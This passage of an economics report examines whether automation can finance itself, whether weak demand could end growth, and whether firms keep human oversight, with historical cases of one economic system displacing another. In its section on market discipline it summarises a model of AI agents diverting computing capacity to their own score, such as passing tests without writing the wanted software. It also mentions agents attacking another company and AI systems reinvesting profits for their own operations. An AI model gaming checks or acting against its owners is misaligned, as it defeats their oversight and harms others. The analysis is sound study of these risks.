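Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could continue without workers' savings. Their model has three inputs: physical capital, human labour and artificial labour. Artificial labour means AI systems and robots that do workers' tasks but that investors can own and multiply like other capital. Automation pays for itself when

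σ_K Y_K + σ_Λ Y_Λ ≥ I

Y_K and Y_Λ are the incomes from physical capital and artificial labour, and σ_K and σ_Λ are the fractions of those incomes that are saved. I is the investment that automation requires, including replacing worn-out machines and AI systems and automating further tasks at a given pace. Edhan and Hellman call the left side minus the right side the breakaway surplus.

This condition is financial, and it can hold without self-replicating capital, which requires machines that can physically build machines. Automation could pay for itself even if people assembled every robot by hand.

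In a small example using their production function, physical capital earns 40% of income, and owners save 40% of what they receive from capital and artificial labour. Artificial labour has 64% of the capacity of the human workforce, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2. Replacing worn-out equipment costs 20 a year. Automating further tasks costs 2 a year at first and 3.2 later, because the cost rises as fewer tasks remain.

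| | 20% of tasks automated | 50% of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 92.5 |
| Wages | 50 | 30.8 |
| Income from artificial labour | 10 | 24.7 |
| Income from physical capital | 40 | 37.0 |
| Savings from the last two | 20 | 24.7 |
| Required investment | 22 | 23.2 |
| Breakaway surplus | −2 | +1.5 |

In the first column, automation depends on workers' savings. If workers save 10% of their wages, they provide 5, which more than fills the gap of 2. In the second column, automation could continue even if workers saved nothing.

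Output falls by 7.5% because the artificial labour has less capacity than the workforce whose tasks it takes over. The surplus still improves because so much income moves from wages to owners that owners' savings rise. Edhan and Hellman prove that this can happen in general, as long as the shift in income covers both the lost output and the rising cost of automating further tasks.

This result shows that automation can continue even if output falls, but it gives little reason to expect output to fall. The analysis takes the pace of automation as given, but a firm comparing costs would usually leave a task to people if AI did less of it for the same money. The firm might still automate the task if it had a subsidy or expected AI to improve soon.

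The breakaway surplus also excludes workers' savings by definition. If workers in the example saved 40% of their income, as owners do, total savings would fall from 40 to 37, while the surplus would rise as before. Moving income from workers to owners gives the economy more to invest only if owners save a substantially larger share of their income than workers do.

An economy can also lose its surplus. If it keeps automating at the same pace until 90% of tasks are automated, required investment reaches 36 but owners save only about 31. At half the pace, required investment would be 28, and savings would again cover it. Edhan and Hellman allow for such a slowdown near full automation.

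Total wages can still rise when automation starts paying for itself. In the model, adding artificial labour always raises owners' savings, but it lowers total wages only if the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is above one divided by capital's share of income. In the example, the elasticity is 2 and the threshold is 2.5, so doubling the artificial labour in the second column raises total wages by about 3%. It raises owners' savings by about a third.

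### Whether the owners of machines save

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) reaches a bleaker conclusion, largely because the machine owners in its model are old and spend everything they have. Each person lives for two periods. Young people do unskilled work and invest half their wages in machines and in their own skills. In old age they live on the returns. The machines, which can perfectly replace unskilled workers, suddenly become ten times as productive.

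| | Before | When machines improve | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of a young worker | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Stock of machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Stock of skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| Output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 22.7 |
| Lifetime wellbeing of those then young | 5.76 | 5.70 | 4.58 |

People who are already old when the machines improve enjoy a windfall. The young earn and save half as much as before, so the next generation has fewer machines and skills to work with. Every later generation is worse off than the ones before the improvement.

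Output nevertheless ends up 25% higher than it started. Sachs and Kotlikoff's figures imply that later generations consume 60% less when young and almost 60% more when old, which counts as a loss because their measure of wellbeing penalises uneven consumption. The published results match a weight of 0.6 on machines and unskilled labour in the production function, but the text of the paper gives 0.5, which would leave output about 20% lower than it started.

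In the model, the government can prevent the harm by taking about a fifth of the machines from the old and paying the profits to the young. Later generations are then almost three times as well off as people were before the machines improved.

The saving rate also matters in related models. *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, models software that lasts longer and so competes with the people who write new code. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, reports two of their simulations. With a low saving rate, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting point, as the capital stock shrinks by 65%. With a high saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off. *Robots*, by Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), also finds that harm to later generations is more likely when saving is low. In some of its cases,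 a small improvement in robots does harm while a large one does good.

These results therefore depend on whether the owners of machines run down their savings like pensioners or keep saving, as the very rich seem to. *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) cites evidence that even the wealthiest households save at high rates, contrary to a standard model in which they eventually spend far more than their income. Profits and rents also paid for Britain's industrialisation. A shortage of savings therefore looks unlikely if a few rich people own most of the machines, as Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, thinks they may. It is more plausible if ordinary people saving for retirement own most of them.

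### Savings that rise with wealth

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, assumes that owners value wealth for its own sake. The richer they are, the lower the return they will accept for holding it. In the long run the interest rate is

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

If owners' impatience (ρ) is 7% and the strength of their desire for wealth (θ) is 1, the interest rate falls from 3.5% to 1.75% as their wealth (W) rises from 1 to 3. When AI shifts income to these owners, they save more, which makes it cheaper to finance still more capital.

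The economy can therefore settle in one of two states, one with too little capital for AI to be worth using and one with more capital and widespread AI. Solving the model with Caballero's illustrative values gives about a third more capital in the second state, an interest rate of 2.6% instead of 3.0%, and wages almost 4% higher. Workers' share of income is lower, at 62% instead of 67%.

The economy moves from the first state to the second only through a period of excessive optimism, when high share prices encourage firms to build new capital, because investors with accurate expectations would never cause the move. If the boom lasts long enough, the economy keeps this capital after share prices fall; otherwise, it returns to the first state. Owners carry the risk, since they consume less to pay for the investment and then lose money on overpriced shares.

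Workers gain in Caballero's model because it limits the amount of AI that firms can use. Wages stay flat while firms are still adding AI, then start rising again once AI reaches its limit and further investment goes into equipment for workers. Without the limit, wages would stay flat however much the owners invested, much as they do in Restrepo's model of full automation. Caballero's model therefore supports the claim that owners could finance an AI-driven economy more strongly than the claim that workers would share in its growth.

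### The claim that mass unemployment must end growth

The more popular worry is that nobody would be able to buy what the machines produce. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028, imagines US unemployment at 10.2%. It is explicitly a scenario, not a prediction. According to Lichtenberg (2026), share prices in the scenario have fallen 38% and layoffs have started a deflationary spiral. Fortune (2026) describes how AI first brings record profits and then causes layoffs that ruin the consumers those profits depend on. Citrini calls the output that AI adds to the national accounts "ghost GDP".

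Imas illustrates the argument with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts, using equipment that belongs to ten owners. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to picking coconuts and may be better off, because fish get cheaper. When machines also take over the coconut picking, the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so total demand is 200 units, although the machines could produce 10,000.

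In his model of a whole economy, households spend a baseline amount plus a fraction of their income. Workers spend 90% of each extra dollar and owners 20%. Firms produce only what they can sell, so output is

Y = C₀ / (1 − c)

C₀ is baseline spending and c is the average fraction of income that people spend. With labour's share of income at 60%, c is 0.62, and baseline spending of 38 gives an output of 100. If AI then cuts labour's share to 5% and prices by 30%, c falls to 0.235. If baseline spending rises only to 40, because people already have most of what they want, output falls to about 52.

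Output falls this far only if labour's share collapses and workers get no comparable income from dividends or the state. Imas doubts that governments would do nothing while the economy shrank, and expects people to keep an advantage in some physical and personal work during a gradual transition.

For output to fall, owners must also run out of things to buy. Lighting became about 40,000 times cheaper between 1800 and the 1990s, but people didn't buy 40,000 times as much. They spent the money on other things, including air conditioning and foreign travel, and owners of AI companies might spend theirs on longer lives. In Imas's example, if cheaper and newer goods doubled baseline spending instead of raising it by 5%, output would fall only once labour's share dropped below about 6%.

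The most restrictive condition concerns what owners do with the money they don't spend. In the simple version of the model, that money disappears. Normally, surplus savings lower interest rates until firms borrow the money and invest it. Imas therefore adds investment and supposes that interest rates can't fall far enough for that to happen. Firms go on investing only 15% of output, and output falls from 100 to about 37. To keep output at 100, firms would have to invest more than half of it, which he considers unrealistic unless the number of profitable investments grows a lot.

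The theory of self-replicating machines predicts those investments. With capital worth three times output, as in Imas's example, investing half of output would expand the capital stock by almost 12% a year. The self-replicating machines described earlier in this report grew by 15% a year. If machines can profitably build more machines at that rate, owners can invest their savings in them. If land, energy or human bottlenecks make further machines unprofitable, a surplus of savings becomes possible again, but those bottlenecks would already be slowing growth.

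Interest rates are currently high, which doesn't suggest a surplus of savings. Caballero thinks heavy investment in AI is one reason they are high. He also cites a finding by Andrews and Farboodi that news of faster AI adoption lowers yields on longer-term bonds, which fits his expectation that savings will become more plentiful later.

Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, but weak demand could keep growth towards the lower end of forecasts. Citrini's scenario is more plausible as a recession than as the end of growth. Firms can lay people off within weeks, whereas a new power station takes years to build, so spending could fall sharply before investment replaces it.

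### Other customers

Households are not the only buyers. A chip factory can sell to a data centre, which sells computing to a robot maker, whose robots build more chip factories. All these firms have customers, even if no worker ever buys from them. Suppose an economy's spending changes like this:

| Spending | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' consumption | 60 | 20 |
| Owners' consumption | 15 | 60 |
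| New machines, data centres and power stations | 25 | 320 |
| Total output | 100 | 400 |

Output has quadrupled, but workers consume a third of what they used to. Owners consume four times as much as before, but most of the growth in output comes from investment. The island's owners, who already have all the fish and coconuts they want, could order more machines instead of leaving the existing ones idle.

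Someone still has to want the machines, or their price would fall and investment would stop. Owners may intend to consume more later, or they may simply want to be richer, as Caballero assumes. A government may want a larger army. So the popular argument is right that production needs buyers with money, but those buyers don't have to be workers or buy consumer goods.

Who benefits from production therefore depends on who controls the spending. If the pension fund from the beginning of the report owned the machines, its trustees could eventually turn the 320 of investment into income for retired teachers. A few billionaires could spend it on themselves, or a government could spend it on weapons. If AI systems controlled the assets and reinvested all the profits in more data centres for their own operations, the economy could keep growing without benefiting anyone. Household consumption, particularly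 among people who own little, would reveal the difference, but GDP would not, because it counts a hospital and a data centre of the same price equally.

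## Competition between firms and the cost of human oversight

An economy that can finance its machines and sell what they make might still contain many firms run by people. Those firms would have to compete with AI-driven ones for customers, workers and investment. The gradual disempowerment argument rests on the assumption that they would lose, because AI-driven firms grow faster and human decisions are slow and expensive.

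### What a growth gap does

Suppose AI-driven firms produce 1% of an economy's output and human-centred firms produce the other 99%. The number of years until the two groups produce equal amounts is

t = ln(99) / ln((1 + g) / (1 + h))

where g is the yearly growth rate of the AI-driven firms and h is that of the human-centred ones, here 3%.

| Growth of AI-driven firms | Years until they produce half of output | Years until they produce 99% |
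|---|---|---|
| 5% | 239 | 478 |
| 10% | 70 | 140 |
| 20% | 30 | 60 |

If AI-driven firms grow at 20% a year, they produce 9% of output after 15 years and 91% after 45. At 5% growth, they need about 240 years to produce half of output. That is nearly a century longer than steady 2% growth has lasted so far, so a gap of two percentage points between their growth rate and that of other firms would probably change long before they became dominant.

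AI-driven firms can overtake human-centred firms without harming them. Human-centred firms shrink only if AI-driven firms take their customers or outbid them for the land, energy and workers they need. The table also measures output at constant prices, so it does not show shares of income. If a sector's prices fall fast enough, its share of income can fall while its output grows, as has happened in computing.

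Human-centred firms can close the gap by adopting AI themselves. No firm then has to go bankrupt, but the people who used to make the decisions still lose that role. A low rate of business failure therefore wouldn't show that human decision-making was safe.

### Survival of the profitable

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, compared firms to thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where travellers will still be moving without knowing their plans. In the same way, only firms that make profits survive, whatever their managers intended.

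To survive, a firm needs a positive profit, which may be far below the largest possible one. Its survival depends on how it compares with its actual rivals. Firms run by people could therefore fall far short of the best possible business practice and still last for generations. They would be in danger only once a better rival arrived.

Luck can also keep a firm alive. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. A firm that has lasted a century may be well run, or it may be one of the few lucky survivors among the many that started.

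In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that firms which behave as if they were maximising returns gain the resources to expand, while other firms lose resources and need outside money to survive (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2002, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*). If Friedman was right and AI makes more profitable decisions, firms that insist on human decisions will eventually need a subsidy. Under Alchian's weaker claim, they can last as long as they cover their costs. Stephen Enke limited the stronger claim to firms in active competition, so a monopoly could keep its human managers for much longer.

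Competition can take a very long time to shrink a less profitable firm's share of capital. Suppose two firms start at equal size and reinvest everything they earn, one at a return of 10% a year and the other at 8%. The weaker firm takes about 120 years to fall to a tenth of their combined capital. Even if it earned nothing, this would take 23 years. Price cuts work faster. If the stronger firm charges so little that its rival loses 10% of its capital each year, the rival loses half its capital in under seven years. The danger to a human-run firm therefore depends more on whether rivals push prices below its costs than on how much more they earn.

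### When the better firm or investor wins

Blume and Easley tested Friedman's claim in a model where each firm has one owner and grows only by reinvesting its revenue. They found that a firm's survival depends on its return multiplied by its owner's patience. For example, a firm that earns 10% while its owner withdraws 5% of the total each year grows by a factor of 1.10 × 0.95, or 4.5%. A firm that earns 8% while its owner withdraws 2% grows by 5.8%, so the less profitable firm gains share. The more profitable firm reliably gains share only when the owners are equally patient.

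Even then, the result can be inefficient, because prices change as firms grow. For example, AI-run delivery firms might undercut human drivers while electricity is cheap, then push up its price as they expand, making human drivers competitive again. Blume and Easley construct examples in which such cycles never settle down, and one in which the economy produces less than its resources allow.

Firms can also raise money from investors. If every investor could tell which firms were worse, nobody would fund those firms. When investors disagree, a badly run firm can survive as long as its backers have money, so which firms survive depends on which investors grow rich.

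Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One investor knows this and another thinks the chance is 50%. On every toss, they bet all their wealth against each other, each splitting it between heads and tails according to the chances they believe in. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the accurate investor has about 7.5 times as much as the other. But if the accurate investor spends 3% of their wealth after each toss and the other spends nothing, the accurate investor ends up with about a third as much as the other.

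Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved a general version of the first case. Among investors who are equally patient and choose how much to save, those who predict accurately become the richest and drive the others out. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain that this holds when markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible outcome. Survival then depends on patience and accuracy, and an investor's appetite for risk makes no difference.

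Real markets are incomplete, so the result can fail in them. If some investors are too optimistic about an asset, they can push its price so high that accurate investors prefer to spend more now and save less. The optimists may then end up with all the wealth. An investment boom in AI-run firms is therefore poor evidence that AI makes better business decisions.

If AI systems turn out to be better forecasters than people, investors who rely on their own judgment will tend to lose wealth to those who let AI choose their investments. The wealth can still belong to people. For example, the trustees of a teachers' pension fund could hand every investment decision to an AI system and go on paying pensions. This competition directly affects who makes the decisions, but has much less effect on who benefits from them. The main exception is that money paid out to people is not reinvested, which slows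 the growth of funds and firms alike.

### The hour of review

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to fall behind partly because AI will make better decisions than people. Simple arithmetic shows why firms would face pressure to reduce oversight even if AI's decisions were no better.

Suppose a job takes one hour of work and one hour of human review. If AI does the work ten times faster, the job takes 66 minutes instead of 120. If AI does the work instantly, the job still takes an hour, so the firm only doubles its pace. After that, the firm can go faster only by reducing review. If people review one job in five, the average time falls to 12 minutes, and the firm is ten times as fast as it was without AI.

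The firm could also hire more reviewers, but then its wage bill would rise in step with its output. Kulveit and colleagues add two reasons this would be unattractive. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that have few equivalents for AI. Once people expect AI to take over a skill, they also have less reason to spend years learning it, so good reviewers may become harder to find.

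Software firms are the best place to look for this pressure, because AI already writes much of their code. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can check before the changes become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output of pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

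| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with written comments from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before. Towards the end of the period, the company also began to let some changes through on automated approval alone, so for those changes AI both did the work and decided to accept it.

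If the 89% also applies to early 2025, people looked at more than twice as many pull requests by the end of the period as they did then. But the number that no person looked at rose roughly ninefold.

Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. As He and colleagues point out, these measures could miss security holes, outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

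The company also set its developers' target, but it did not choose when each of them started using AI. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same months. In their main estimate, they attribute a rise of about 46% to AI, much less than the doubling in the raw figures. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only about 14% and 18%, with weak statistical support, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

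Other companies show a weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the public code of 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those written with AI. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so a few heavy users may account for it. Among developers who run fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell below 30%. However, that group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI cannot explain all of the difference from other developers.

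Review is often light even where there is little commercial pressure. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) covers, nobody else reviewed or commented on 79% of the accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI. Many open-source projects have no customers to lose, and their maintainers may skip review simply because it is tedious. If so, reducing competition between firms would not lead them to review more.

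These studies show that people review a smaller share of the work when AI produces more of it. None of them compares the profits or market shares of firms that review everything with those of firms that don't, so whether reviewing everything loses a firm business is still untested.

### When oversight pays

Human review is a cost, but so are the mistakes it prevents. A firm gains from reviewing a job when

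c < p × d × L

Human review saves a firm money when pdL > c, where p is the chance of a serious error, d is the fraction of such errors that the reviewer catches, L is what an error costs the firm, and c is the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs $100, one job in 1,000 contains a serious error, and reviewers catch half of them. Review then saves money if an error costs more than $200,000. A design flaw in a bridge could easily cost that much, but a clumsy sentence in an advertisement could not. Competition favours firms that keep their reviewers in markets where errors are this expensive.

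Automated review weakens this protection. If a program catches 40% of the errors at almost no cost, and a person catches only a further 10%, human review is worth its cost only when an error costs over $1 million. Better AI weakens the protection further by making errors rarer. If errors become ten times rarer, the threshold rises to $10 million.

The law affects L directly. When a faulty medical program injures a patient, the firm's loss depends on whether a court makes it pay. Strict liability would give firms a commercial reason to keep checking, and insurers might also require checks. If the victims bear the loss, a firm can save money by checking less, even when this leaves society worse off.

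Rare disasters also make it slow to find out whether skipping review was a mistake. Suppose firms that skip review pull ahead of their careful rivals by 2% a year, but each has a 3% yearly chance of an error that destroys it. After ten years, 74% of them are still in business and look successful, since they are 22% larger than their careful rivals. But counting the firms that failed, the group as a whole is 10% smaller than if all of them had been careful.

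In theory, caution can help firms survive over longer periods. According to Blume and Easley's survey, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found that firms which maximise the expected payout to their owners are not the ones most likely to survive. Their owners take out so much in dividends that a long enough run of bad luck bankrupts them. However, a careful firm may have to wait decades to benefit from its caution, and a rival with lower costs could ruin it in the meantime.

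### Whether prices can discipline misaligned AI

Some of the most damaging errors would come from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its owners did not intend. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, examines how far ordinary market prices would restrain such systems. In his model, each firm owns computing capacity and lets an AI agent decide how to use it. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and a separate score of its own. For instance, a coding agent might put effort into passing tests without writing the software that the firm wanted.

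The agent diverts capacity to its own score until

m × (extra profit from useful work) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

The right side is the extra score from diverting one more unit of capacity, where b is the capacity already diverted, ψ is how much the agent cares about the score, and b₀ controls how quickly the reward for diversion falls. On the left side, m is the fraction of income that firms expect to keep after a possible disaster that would hit all of them. That disaster becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity in total.

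Price adjustment tends to reduce diversion. If agents everywhere divert more, less useful AI work is available and firms want fewer workers, so wages fall. The remaining AI work becomes more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to it. The shared risk of disaster has the opposite effect, because a likely disaster makes future profits less attractive, while an agent keeps its score whatever happens.

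With one set of illustrative numbers, the economy can end up with agents diverting about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The middle outcome is unstable, but the other two can both persist with the same technology and the same agents' goals. Which of them occurs depends on expectations, because the agents divert more when everyone expects more diversion. In this example, even the low-diversion outcome carries about a 14% chance of a disaster that destroys 99% of output, and in the high-diversion outcome that disaster is almost certain.

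In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make the false score harder to earn. More verification does not always help, because when all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and undoes part of the gain. If all firms instead moved a little money from AI capacity into verification, they would reduce the shared risk with almost no loss of useful output. But no firm has enough reason to do this alone, because most of the benefit goes to others. Competition can therefore leave firms with too much AI and too little verification, even if paying for verification never drives any of them out of business.

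Many firms may also buy their AI from the same provider. If one system controls the agents of many firms, it has more reason to avoid a disaster that would hit all of them. But it also has more influence over wages, which gives it more reason to divert capacity, since this keeps its firms' wage bills down. A shared provider can therefore reduce or increase diversion, depending on which effect is stronger.

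Pinter asked four language models for plausible values and received twelve sets of answers. Their central guesses imply that agents divert 1% to 7% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common disaster is 0.1% to 1.3%. With all twelve sets, only the low-diversion outcome is possible. This is weak evidence, because the low diversion comes mostly from the models' guesses, and Pinter has no data on how much capacity real agents divert.

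The model's firms cannot produce anything without AI, so it cannot show whether human-run firms would survive. Price discipline in the model also depends on useful AI becoming more valuable when it is scarce. In the economy of self-replicating machines described earlier in this report, each machine produces the same amount however many there are, so price discipline would disappear just as AI took over the work.

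### Pledges and pauses at AI laboratories

AI companies face the same choice between speed and caution when they develop new systems. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development even if its rivals continued. The competitive argument predicts this, because a company that pauses alone loses ground while its rivals still create much of the risk it hoped to prevent.

Later in the year, however, laboratories paused training or withheld models, so competition had evidently not made it impossible to stop. Pinter's example of harm to other firms is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a laboratory can also suffer directly from its own system's behaviour, through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, so caution may be in its commercial interest when the danger is that visible.

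A short pause delays a laboratory much less than permanent oversight does. A laboratory that stops for a month falls a month behind and then keeps pace with its rivals. If human review halves its speed, it loses half a month every month and is a year behind after two years. The pauses of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of whether laboratories would maintain close human review year after year. Withholding a finished model is a larger sacrifice than a short pause, because the laboratory has already paid for the training and gives up the sales.

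Frontier laboratories could also agree to slow down together, because there are few of them. By Alchian's reasoning, none would then lose its place, since a firm's survival depends on how it performs relative to its actual rivals. The laboratories would need a way to check that everyone kept to the agreement, and it would fail if a government backed a laboratory that refused. Thousands of software companies could hardly make a similar agreement about code review, so common rules for them would have to come from the law or from customers who insist on human checks.

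## Historical cases of one economic system displacing another

Firms compete under laws that a government enforces, but no such authority governs competition between states or whole economic systems. These have replaced one another through conquest, migration and imitation as well as through lower prices. The gradual disempowerment argument assumes that states which keep relying on people will lose ground to states that don't. If productivity usually decides such contests, the more productive system should have won in most of the historical cases.

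### Farming and foraging

People began to cultivate cereals about 12,000 years ago, and farming eventually replaced hunting and gathering almost everywhere that crops would grow. To test whether this happened because farming was an easier way to get food, Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, estimated how many calories an hour of work produced under each system. He used records of recent foragers and of farmers who had hand tools and plenty of land. For the farmers, he also counted the time spent husking and grinding grain, and the work that went into grain that rotted in storage or was kept for seed.

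Farming returned about 1,040 kilocalories an hour and foraging about 1,660. Farming did slightly worse still once Bowles allowed for the long wait until harvest and the risk of depending on a few crops.

The samples are small, and recent peoples are an imperfect guide to ancient ones. But most of the biases Bowles identifies make early farming look better than it was. Recent farmers had metal tools and crops that their ancestors had improved over thousands of years, while recent foragers mostly live on poor land. Many of the first farmers were also smaller and less healthy than earlier foragers.

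Farming a little could still make sense, even if farming yields less per hour than foraging on average. Full-time foragers spend their last hours of work on the least rewarding plants and animals, and the same hours spent on a small field can yield more. This doesn't explain why people gave up foraging almost entirely, because a family that forages less can keep to the best wild foods, and farming is less likely to yield more than those.

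Bowles looks at what farming did for whole groups. Farming produced more food per acre, and families could raise more children because they moved less. Stored grain and livestock attracted raiders, which gave farmers a reason to invest in weapons. If a valley can feed 50 foragers or 1,000 farmers, the farmers will probably win a fight over it, even if each is shorter, sicker and more overworked.

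Farming replaced foraging slowly. In Europe, it advanced by roughly a kilometre a year, and ancient DNA suggests that migrants brought most of it. Rice domestication in China may have taken 5,000 years. Farming spread even though it probably lowered output per hour at first, and farmers may have lived worse than foragers for a long time.

### British cloth and Indian weavers

Lower prices mattered far more in textiles. India was a major exporter of cloth in the early eighteenth century. By the middle of the nineteenth, it had lost all of its export market and much of its home market, mostly to Britain, according to *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2008). The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated in 1982 how the two countries' shares of world manufacturing output changed (India here includes what are now Pakistan and Bangladesh).

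| Year | India | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| 1800 | 19.7% | 4.3% |
| 1830 | 17.6% | 9.5% |
| 1860 | 8.6% | 19.9% |
| 1900 | 1.7% | 18.5% |

Bairoch's world total grew by about 45% between 1750 and 1830, so his figures imply that Indian output barely changed over those 80 years, even though India's share fell. They imply that output then fell by about 40% over the next 30 years. *India and the great divergence*, which estimates Indian output back to 1600, puts the first decline earlier, with a small drop in industrial output between 1800 and 1830. Both sets of estimates depend on thin records, but both indicate that Indian manufacturers eventually lost output as well as share.

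British machines were only one cause of the decline of Indian weaving. Clingingsmith and Williamson give more weight in the eighteenth century to the break-up of the Mughal Empire and more frequent droughts, and more weight in the nineteenth to cheap British cloth. Droughts matter because when harvests fail, grain prices rise, employers have to pay higher wages, and cloth costs more to make. India's income had also been falling behind Britain's since well before the factories. Its output per head was over 60% of Britain's in 1600 and under 15% by 1871. In absolute terms, India's output per head fell during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and stabilised in the nineteenth, so average income was roughly steady while Indian weavers were losing their customers.

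Political power affected the cloth trade in both Britain and India. Parliament restricted imports of Indian printed cotton in 1701 and banned people from wearing most of it in 1721, which protected British cloth makers decades before they had good machines. By the time machinery had made British cloth cheap, Britain ruled much of India, and its officials kept import duties there low until after the First World War. British rule therefore made it much harder for Indians to respond as other countries did, by taxing imports while their own manufacturers gained experience. Indian entrepreneurs still opened steam-powered mills in Bombay from the 1850s.

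### Japan's industrialisation under threat

Japan faced the same competition but continued to govern itself. American warships arrived in 1853, and treaties soon limited Japanese import duties to about 5%. In 1868 reformers seized power in the name of the Meiji emperor. They hired foreign engineers, opened model factories, introduced conscription and replaced the feudal domains with a central state. They sold most of the factories to private owners in the 1880s.

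Japan was still poor when it defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and when it regained full control of its import duties in 1911. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Japanese output per head rose from 23% of the British level in 1870 to 28% in 1913. Japan's government put enough of the country's modest income into the army, the navy and the industries that supplied them to secure independence long before the country caught up with Britain.

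In Meiji Japan, the old system's privileged class, the samurai, lost their stipends and their exclusive right to bear arms. Some rebelled in 1877, and the new conscript army defeated them. Many others became officials, officers and teachers. Farmers paid for much of the government's reforms through a land tax.

Japan survived as a state by giving up its own economic system. A state that adopts AI because its neighbours have done so could likewise survive while its people lose their role in running it. A count of surviving states or firms would not show this loss.

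### Kingdoms, cities and leagues

The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. His *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) attributes much of the change to war. Cannon, fortresses and standing armies became so expensive that rulers needed a large population and plenty of trade to tax or borrow from. Rulers who lacked these had to copy those who had them or submit to them.

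Wealth per person did not decide these contests. The Italian city-states were among the richest places in Europe when a French army invaded in 1494, and most of them lost their independence in the decades of war that followed. A kingdom could outspend a richer city on war because it had far more people. For example, a city might have 100,000 people who each produce 150 units of output, and a kingdom might have 15 million who each produce 100. If the city spends 20% of its output on war and the kingdom spends only 3%, the kingdom still spends 15 times as much.

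The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt thought war was only part of the explanation. In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), he compared kingdoms and city-states with the Hanseatic League, an association of northern European trading towns that was strong enough to defeat Denmark in 1370. The League had no ruler who could bind its members, so a king who signed a treaty with it could not be sure that every town would keep to the terms. Kings could make firmer promises and, over time, standardise coins, weights and courts across a large territory, which made trade cheaper. Kings preferred to deal with one another, and many towns left the League for the protection of a nearby prince. The League's last assembly met in 1669.

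Leaving the Hanseatic League did not ruin its merchants. Hamburg became one of Europe's great ports and is still a self-governing state within Germany. Some city-states also lasted a long time, and Venice kept its independence until Napoleon took it in 1797. Over about three centuries, the sovereign state displaced these rivals, partly by force and partly because others found it easier to deal with.

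### Guilds

The long survival of European guilds suggests that productive economic systems do not reliably drive out wasteful ones. A guild was an association of craftsmen or merchants with the exclusive right to practise a trade in a certain place, and some parts of Europe had guilds for more than 800 years. In *The European Guilds* (2019), the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie argues that they mostly raised prices, resisted new methods and kept out women, Jews and migrants. They survived because they gave rulers a share of the gains through taxes, fees and loans, and rulers enforced their privileges in return.

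The economic historian S. R. Epstein defended guilds as a good way to train apprentices and spread skills. If he was right, guilds lasted partly because they were useful, but that alone doesn't explain why they needed the law to keep competitors out.

Competition did weaken guilds in England and the Netherlands, where merchants could move work to villages outside guild control. In much of continental Europe, governments abolished them by decree. Revolutionary France did so in 1791, French armies carried the policy abroad, and several German states waited until the 1860s. On Ogilvie's account, laws that reserve work for humans could also last for generations, as long as those who benefit have influence over the state. Such laws would be less secure if a foreign power could impose its own by force.

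### The end of slavery

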